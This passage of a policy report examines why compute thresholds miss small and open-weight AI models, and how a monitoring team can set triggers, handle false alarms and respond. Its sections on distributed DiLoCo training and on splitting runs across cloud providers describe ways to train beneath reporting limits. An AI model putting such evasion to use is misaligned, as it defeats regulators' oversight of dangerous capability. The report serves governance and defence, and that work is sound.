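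It is hard to count a distilled model's compute in a way that puts it over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Besides the training in the table, generating R1's answers for the Qwen student took perhaps another 3 × 10^20 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but rules generally leave out the teacher's training. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba's original training of the student, on roughly 18 trillion tokens, took about 3.5 × 10^24. Even if a regulator counted all of this, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

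When a model gains an ability through distillation, its teacher model already had that ability. If the teacher is a leading closed model, its developer has probably tested it already, and defenders can use the usual lag to estimate roughly when the ability will appear in other models. This warning is useful for the spread of existing abilities, but less so when the student gains a further skill from its own practice, as GLM-5.3 probably did.

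### Computation moved from training to use

None of the thresholds in force counts the compute that people spend when they run a model. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective training exponent = training exponent + 0.7 × inference exponent

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute has an effective exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in force, but it would still legally count as a 10^24 FLOP model.

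Ord warns that many techniques stop helping well before that point. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found such plateaus in every half-year of data. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that training with a tenth of the compute requires about 25 times as much inference, although those two token counts imply about 14 times. Either way, extra inference can probably make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute, but not a thousandfold one.

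Extra inference also tends to help small models least on harder tasks, where it would matter most. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model with nine times as much compute as the smaller one. The larger model gained five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test of tool use.

These results support keeping training thresholds but are less reassuring about hacking. Ord expects inference to help most where a computer can check the answer, and an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works. The cost is also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reaching a given score on a broad set of tests becomes 73 times cheaper each year, though other methods give figures from 27 to 32,000. At 73 times a year, a 25-fold surcharge would disappear in about nine months.

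A legislator could add inference compute to the total, but the same model file would then be regulated or not depending on how someone ran it. Ord points out that thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and that regulating dangerous uses is much harder. He also sees a benefit, since fewer people can afford to misuse an open-weight model that needs a huge inference budget to be dangerous.

### Better algorithms

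Improved training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Rahman uses an estimate of threefold progress a year. If that rate has held since lawmakers chose the 10^25 threshold in 2023, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 27 in three years, and a run of about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP could now match what 10^25 achieved then. Such a run would use only about four times the compute of the EU's lower threshold.

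This seems to be a reason to lower the upper threshold every year, yet France and Germany want to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI Act's wording gives another argument for raising it, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. Those models now use far more compute than in 2023, so a relative threshold should rise with them. But catching models that can do a fixed harm, such as building a working browser exploit, requires a threshold that falls over time, so a single number can't serve both purposes.

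Regulators can adjust a compute threshold for steady progress, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it is harder to adjust for changes in how developers use compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a science test, and o1, which was probably built on it, scored 77%. The extra training that taught o1 to reason at length probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. Using that much compute for more of the original training would have made almost no difference. A threshold based on total FLOP counts both kinds of training equally.

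### Small specialised models

A biological design tool can fall outside these laws however much compute was used to train it. The EU's test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, images or video, and California's definition requires generality of output. The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 22 times the old federal threshold for biological models, but the Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, the month after the order that set the threshold lapsed.

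Even the old threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models would miss smaller tools. Retraining AlphaFold 2 might cost $50,000. At $3.50 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per GPU, that buys about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. A separate biological threshold is still sensible, since it can be much lower than the general one without covering every chatbot. But progress in these tools depends more on data than on compute, so requiring developers to report training on sensitive viral data would probably give better warning.

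### Training spread over many sites

The third premise, that large compute is visible, depends on developers training in large data centres. They prefer to because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly during training. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends a compressed record of what changed. The sites combine these records, update their copies and continue. This can work over an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

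Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site below the computing power of 16 H100 GPUs, a registration limit that researchers have proposed for an international treaty. The table's last column gives the compute an efficient run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

| Line to cross | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent efficient run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 (proposed treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
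| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The efficiency losses are large. Copies of the model trained at separate sites diverge, and each site can hold only a fairly small model, so the evader trains it for much longer than is ideal. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets a model about as good as one trained efficiently with GPT-4's compute. Rahman considers the estimate's penalty for overtraining too harsh for models trained moderately past the ideal point, but here the excess is 51-fold. The paper's conclusion that such runs could match current frontier models therefore looks too strong.

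The simulated runs also last about two years. By the time a small group finished one, it could probably download a better model for free. Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulation extrapolates them to about 150 times as many copies for the 10^26 run.

Splitting up the hardware makes dishonesty harder to detect but doesn't change a developer's legal duties, since the operations count wherever they take place. The EU relies on providers to report their own models, so a dishonest developer could already stay silent about a run in an ordinary data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an easier method, in which a developer splits one run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report, much as money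 launderers split up bank deposits. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that no government could realistically control it.

A network of 34 sites still needs 544 advanced chips, and somebody has to buy them. Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and requiring registration of clusters with a lot of memory as well as fast ones. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve little, since each site sends less data than an ordinary household connection can carry. All this matters for catching a wealthy company or a state, but a criminal group would find it much easier to use a modified open-weight model.

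### Whether small budgets catch up

Some researchers think all such rules will work only for a limited time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, compares a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. The gap in prediction error between their models first widens and then shrinks, according to a summary in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026).

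The gap between small and large models shrinks because extra compute has diminishing returns. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of a model's avoidable errors. A small model makes 100 such errors, and a large one with 1,000 times the compute makes 34, a gap of 66. Later, better chips and algorithms give both 1,000 times more effective compute. The small model now makes 34 errors and the large one 12, a gap of 22. The large model's developer can't widen that gap beyond 34 by spending more, because the small model makes only 34 avoidable errors.

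Today, $1,000 buys roughly 10^20 FLOP. With algorithms improving threefold and chips giving 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, a $1,000 run would match today's 10^25 FLOP runs in about eight years. A $1 million run would match them in a little over three years, using less than 3 × 10^23 actual FLOP.

That forecast assumes small developers get new algorithms as soon as large ones do, which will not happen if frontier labs keep them secret. It also assumes all developers train on similar data. The researchers are unsure whether their model would hold if leading systems learned from synthetic data or their own experience and gained skills not found in human text. They also accept that small advantages can have large effects in competitive settings such as cybersecurity.

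The gap between open and closed models has not clearly narrowed since early 2025, but the leading open developers have large and growing budgets, so their progress is a poor test of what $1,000 can buy. Puri provides a better test, reporting that across more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach a given mid-range benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. However, developers may have tuned some of those models to the benchmarks.

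It hardly matters for early warning whether small developers catch up with large ones. A cheap model that can do what Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026 will be as dangerous to unpatched software as Mythos Preview was, even if the frontier is far ahead by then. Better defences may have reduced the danger by that time, and large developers will usually have demonstrated the ability first.

### What the thresholds still do

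Lawmakers meant compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and thresholds can be useful for this without predicting exactly how capable each model is. According to Epoch AI, training compute is a practical measure because developers decide roughly how much to use before they begin, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. New capabilities will also probably keep appearing first in the models that cost most to train.

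The EU's duty to notify can give early warning that dangerous capability is spreading beyond frontier labs. It applies as soon as a provider knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be months before release. Outsiders learn of a notification only if someone tells them, so a monitoring team should ask the Commission or the developer for the results of any dangerous-capability tests.

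Small groups also depend on large ones for base models. Most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face derive from 52 base models, many of which cost millions of dollars to train, so a rule covering the base model can require testing before thousands of derivatives exist. A compute threshold only covers base models trained with more compute than it specifies, and DeepSeek-V3 used a third of that amount.

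Below 10^25 FLOP, the EU also has the fewest requirements for open-source models, which are the most relevant here. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. They must still publish a summary of the training data, which a monitoring team can check for unusual material from a risky field.

### Lower lines and different ones

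Lowering the EU's upper threshold to 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3. Ruiloba Portilla describes a much stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development. The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and ban further training of existing models above 10^23. Rahman works at MIRI, and the simulated evasion targets this proposal, so the criticism comes from people who want the rule to succeed.

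Even MIRI's compute thresholds would miss most of what small groups do. The reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero took around 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit for further training. But distilling R1 into Qwen takes 130 times less compute than the limit, and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 2,400 times less. A limit low enough to cover such work would also affect many students and hospitals.

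Puri found a similar conflict when comparing harmful campaigns with ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls. Every ordinary use in the comparison needed more computing than any of the campaigns. This is a strong argument against restricting access to chips at such low levels of computing, but a weaker one against a rule that only requires developers to file a form.

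Other proposals change which compute counts. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, which would have covered R1-Zero, whose fine-tuning used a fifth. For distilled models, they suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold. If a regulator multiplied the Qwen student's total training compute by ten, the result would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold, but multiplying only the distillation compute would give less than a thousandth of the threshold. Ord instead suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning, but he thinks this would blur the rule.

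The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is the best answer in current law to most of these blind spots, but it works only after someone has noticed the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, far too few to search Hugging Face as well as examine the large developers. A monitoring team could give the panel its test results. Even then, a provider would have to carry out the duties that come with designation, and an anonymous uploader may never respond.

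## Combining signals and deciding when to act

Compute thresholds miss most small projects, so a monitoring team has to combine several weaker signals. It should decide in advance how to respond to each one, because once a warning comes there will be little time, and the people giving advice may have products to sell or models to defend.

### Building a watch

The team starts by naming the capability it fears, precisely enough to test for. For example, "a downloadable model can attack a small company's network from start to finish without human help" is precise enough, while "advanced hacking" is too vague. UK AISI's 32-step simulated network tests something close to this. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so in one of ten attempts.

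The team then lists the signals that would probably come first and sets the level at which each one triggers a closer test. Suppose the team chooses three completed attacks in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10%, which is roughly what Kimi K3's result suggests, would reach that level by luck about 7% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 50% would miss it about 5% of the time. Three in ten is therefore a sensible trigger for repeating the test, but too weak for a public warning.

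The level that triggers action should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones because, as Tse and colleagues argue, the developer of an open-weight model can't watch its users or close their accounts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber and biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. An attacker may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is the weaker model.

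Finally, each trigger needs a named person who can approve spending on a test the same day, and someone outside the team who has agreed to receive the result. For example, an evaluator might have a week to repeat a test, and the head of the team might then have a day to call the national cyber agency if the repeat test confirms the result.

Choosing the trigger beforehand also helps to settle arguments. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cybersecurity skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3, a different and weaker model, had never managed to run code of its choice on ExploitBench. A team that had already chosen the first such success by an open-weight model as its trigger would have known to test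 GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 succeeded on seven flaws.

A trigger is only useful if somebody runs the test promptly. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of the company's multi-stage attacks, mainly because it couldn't sustain a long chain of dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three, a clear change. A team that waited for the news would have learned this on October 30, when Pogorelec reported it, about two months after the weights came out.

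The table fills in a plan for cyber capability. The lead times are rough because they come from a handful of cases.

| Signal and trigger | Source | Lead time | Common false alarm | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A closed model completes the simulated network in at least half its attempts | Tests by frontier labs and government institutes | About 4 to 7 months until an open model matches it | The practice network has no active defenders, so the skill may not carry over to a well-run company | Evaluators plan the same test for each strong open release; the cyber agency tells software makers to prepare |
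| A developer announces a strong open-weight model but hasn't published the weights | Company announcements and hosted versions | Two days to two weeks until release | High scores on public benchmarks that the model has partly memorised | Evaluators test the hosted version and ask for early access |
| An open-weight model completes the network in three of ten attempts | The team's own tests | None before spread; perhaps weeks or months before reported use | Luck, or progress left on the target by an earlier run | Evaluators repeat the test on a private network; the cyber agency issues a warning if the result holds |
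| A derivative clearly beats its parent on harmless hacking exercises | Hugging Face and other hosting sites | Unknown | The parent refused some exercises and the derivative did not | Evaluators run a full test before anyone contacts the uploader |
| A public scaffold halves the cost per success | GitHub, research papers and leaderboards | Days to months until attackers adopt it | The scaffold simply uses more tokens | Evaluators rerun known models with equal budgets |
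| Attackers' files name an open-weight model | Security firms and national agencies | None for the first victims | A research prototype, as with PromptLock | The cyber agency alerts likely targets; evaluators test that model in the same scaffold |

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Dangerous models are rare among uploads, so even an accurate screen will mostly flag harmless ones. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people upload 100,000 models and ten of them are dangerous. An automatic screen catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of flags that are real is:

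dc / (dc + hf)

Here d is the number of dangerous models, c is the share of them the screen catches, h is the number of harmless models, and f is the share of them it wrongly flags. On average, the screen flags 9.5 dangerous models and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,010 flags are correct.

The team then gives every flagged model a second test, which catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 8.6 dangerous models and ten harmless ones remain flagged. The team then has about 19 models to examine closely instead of 1,010, and 46% of them are dangerous.

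The second test, running UK AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, is affordable. It would cost about $400 per model, or roughly $400,000 for all 1,010 models, and less if many of them were small.

The 46% figure depends heavily on how many dangerous models there are, which nobody knows. If there were one instead of ten, only about 8% of the flags that survived both tests would be real.

The benefit of a second test also depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. Suppose the second test also flags 20% of the harmless models that the first flagged, instead of 1%. About 200 harmless models would then remain flagged, and only 4% of the flagged models would be dangerous. If the second test repeated all of the first test's false alarms, that share would be slightly lower than after the first test alone, because the second test would also have missed a dangerous model.

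In practice, two tests can easily be wrong at the same time. For example, if both use popular open-source programs, a model could pass both by recalling memorised code rather than through skill. The second test should therefore use private code, and preferably a different scaffold too. The team can measure the overlap by running both tests on models it knows are harmless and counting how often both raise an alarm.

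A stricter first screen reduces the work but misses more dangerous models. If it caught 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would produce 107 flags. After the second test, 86% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the team would have missed nearly four of the ten dangerous models instead of one or two.

How sure the team needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Acting makes sense when:

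probability that the alarm is real > cost of acting / harm avoided if it is real

Suppose privately warning a software maker costs $20,000 in staff time and would prevent $1 million of damage if the danger is real. The warning is worth sending if the probability of danger is above 2%, which it is after the second test but not after the first. Now suppose getting a model removed would cost an innocent researcher $200,000 in lost work and would prevent only $250,000 of damage because copies survive elsewhere. Removal would require 80% confidence, which neither test provides. These costs are also invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but they show why different responses need different alarm levels.

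### How much usable warning remains

Defenders can use only part of the capability lag, because they need time to notice the danger and time to respond:

usable warning = capability lag − detection delay − response time

The detection delay runs from the day a closed model first has the dangerous capability to the day defenders learn that they need to act. A negative result means an open-weight model had the capability before defenders were ready.

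On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after a lag of 131 days. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 but published it on July 17, the same day UK AISI published its own results. Axios had already reported on June 25 that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks or finding flaws.

The table uses an invented figure of 30 days for defenders to respond. The first row also uses an invented figure of 30 days for them to recognise what Opus 4.6 can do.

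| What prompts defenders to act | Date | Detection delay | Usable warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test of Opus 4.6 | March 7 | 30 days | 71 days |
| Graphistry's and Semgrep's results | June 25 | 140 days | −39 days |
| CAISI's assessment, if shared privately on completion | July 8 | 153 days | −52 days |
| CAISI's and UK AISI's published results | July 17 | 162 days | −61 days |

Publishing the CAISI assessment as soon as it was finished would have saved nine days, while starting from the closed model would have saved 132 days. Tests of open-weight models are still needed to show whether the expected ability has arrived, but they come too late to be the main warning.

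Response times vary a lot. With the same 101-day head start, a browser maker that needs seven days to respond would finish 94 days early, while a router maker that needs 120 days would finish 19 days late.

Nobody knew in February that the lag would be 131 days. UK AISI's tests in 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months. A defender who planned for a six-month lag would have expected a match in early August, seven weeks after GLM-5.2 actually came out.

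If a capability first appears outside the frontier labs, the formula has no lag to subtract from. The team can instead use the lead time of another signal, such as the weeks between a new dataset and the first model trained on it, but this will often be shorter than the time needed to respond.

### Responses when nobody can recall the weights

Hugging Face has counted more than 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Nobody can recall those copies, so the best responses happen before release or don't depend on controlling the model.

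Early access can give defenders the most time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Counting from the announcement in April, they had up to 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers outside the project benefited only if a participant found a flaw in software they used, somebody fixed it and they installed the fix. Early access also helps only when the dangerous ability appears in a closed model first.

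Z.ai tried a shorter version with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access while it held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws.

The two-week delay was better than releasing the weights at once, but it was short. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to complete its assessment. In two weeks, a browser maker could issue two weekly updates, while many other companies could barely start on theirs. It is also unclear what the delay achieved. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 says that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected" as training increased, but it contains no results from the safety tests. Z.ai should have published what its partners found and what it changed as a result, leaving out details that would help attackers.

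Only tests run before the weights are public can change the decision to release them. Evaluators can often start with a hosted version. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) says that subscribers could use GLM-5.2 before its weights were released, apparently two days earlier, which is enough time for a few short tests. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

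Evaluators learn little about what capabilities modification could add when they test a model through a company's service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that tests through such a service may give different results, especially for safeguards. Worst-case fine-tuning requires the weights or a developer willing to do it. The most useful agreement would therefore give a government institute the weights confidentially about two months before release, long enough for the institute to train a harmful version and for software makers to respond.

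Faster patching is the most dependable response because it works whichever model an attacker uses and is still useful if the alarm was false. But it can't help with every attack, and some organisations can't act quickly. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Hospitals may need other measures, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet.

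Papadatos was answering Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during its own breach is good evidence that open models help a skilled security team, but weaker evidence about organisations without one.

Shared alerts take little effort and can shorten the detection delay for many organisations at once. A useful alert includes the model and version, the ability, the test, the team's confidence in the result and what recipients should do, but not the method of attack. If a team sent all 1,010 flags from the invented example as alerts, recipients would soon stop reading them and could easily miss the ten that mattered.

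### Who has a mandate

Government institutes can test any open-weight model without permission. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. But CAISI and UK AISI can't order a developer to delay a release, and both concentrate on the strongest models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk does not so far cover open-source models. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them.

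The European Commission has the strongest powers, but its evaluation unit is too small to watch thousands of uploaders. According to Graham Webster of Stanford, Chinese rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse.

Hosting sites can see new models first, but they can remove them only from their own servers. Security companies and research groups do much of the monitoring, but they have no duty to continue. Useful public sources can disappear suddenly, as decomp.dev did when it closed.

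No public body seems to be explicitly responsible for watching hobbyists, small companies and anonymous uploaders for dangerous new abilities. Police and cyber agencies can investigate a suspected crime, but publishing a capable model usually isn't one. *Beyond the Binary* distinguishes those who evaluate models from those who enforce rules. Both groups can miss small projects, because evaluators have no power over them and enforcers have no reason to investigate.

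A government could close much of this gap without a new regulator. It could direct and fund its evaluation institute to screen small projects, and require its cyber agency to answer each confirmed alert within a fixed time. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that specialist agencies and AI institutes should exchange information. One of their examples is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which already studies how new technology affects the treaties. Such a board would probably have noticed the dangers of molecule-designing software sooner than a team that followed only AI releases.

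### The November 2026 framework

The framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is the most detailed proposal for deciding whether to release a strong open-weight model. It distinguishes yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer should increase its precautions, from red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes. Developers judge together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. An unacceptable release could therefore become acceptable once a widespread flaw has been fixed.

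The result puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Release the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Stage the release or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release |

The green condition is the framework's best feature because a developer can meet it only by considering what others could turn the model into. Tse and colleagues also want developers to check whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

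The framework's yellow zone is less convincing. Restricting access reduces risk only while the restriction lasts, and a staged release that ends with public weights eventually creates the same exposure as an immediate one. The delay is useful if defenders fix something in the meantime. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai, the model's developer, helped write the framework, and outsiders can't check from the model card whether the risk was acceptable when the weights were released. A stronger rule would require the developer to show, before publishing the weights, that the model had moved from yellow to green.

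The framework also relies on overall judgement instead of setting a numerical test for each factor. That suits an uncertain subject, but two developers could put the same model in different zones. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem with gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed its release for further tests, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

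If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can offer only responses by the wider community. They see hosting sites as the main remaining place to check users' identities and monitor use. The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harm, so a monitoring team can't assume the original developer will act on its warnings.

### What watching costs open research

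Dangerous and harmless projects can look alike from outside. A student who fine-tunes a model to detect malicious software may use the same data as someone who fine-tunes one to write it. Researchers who study how models refuse requests have to publish work on removing refusals. Identity checks on every download would burden the people who find weaknesses as well as those who exploit them.

In the invented example, the first screen flags about 1,000 harmless models. If each had a different uploader, and each uploader spent two days answering the team's questions, innocent people would lose 2,000 working days, or about nine years of one person's work. If the team contacted uploaders only after the second test, the loss would fall to 20 days.

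Even then, slightly more than half of the remaining models would be harmless, so publicly accusing all the uploaders would be wrong more often than right. A researcher can lose a job or a grant over an accusation, and a later correction usually gets less attention. Foreign researchers may face particular suspicion because governments already treat open models as part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

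The team can limit the damage by looking only at public files and judging models by what they can do instead of who made them. It should keep names out of alerts unless there is evidence of intent to cause harm, and let uploaders see and answer the evidence before asking a site to remove anything. In an urgent case, the team may be justified in warning defenders before the uploader responds, since it can describe a model's abilities without accusing its maker.

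The team should also publish how many models it flagged each year and how many of those flags proved wrong. Outsiders could then judge whether the monitoring was worthwhile, and researchers would have less reason to move their work where nobody can see it.
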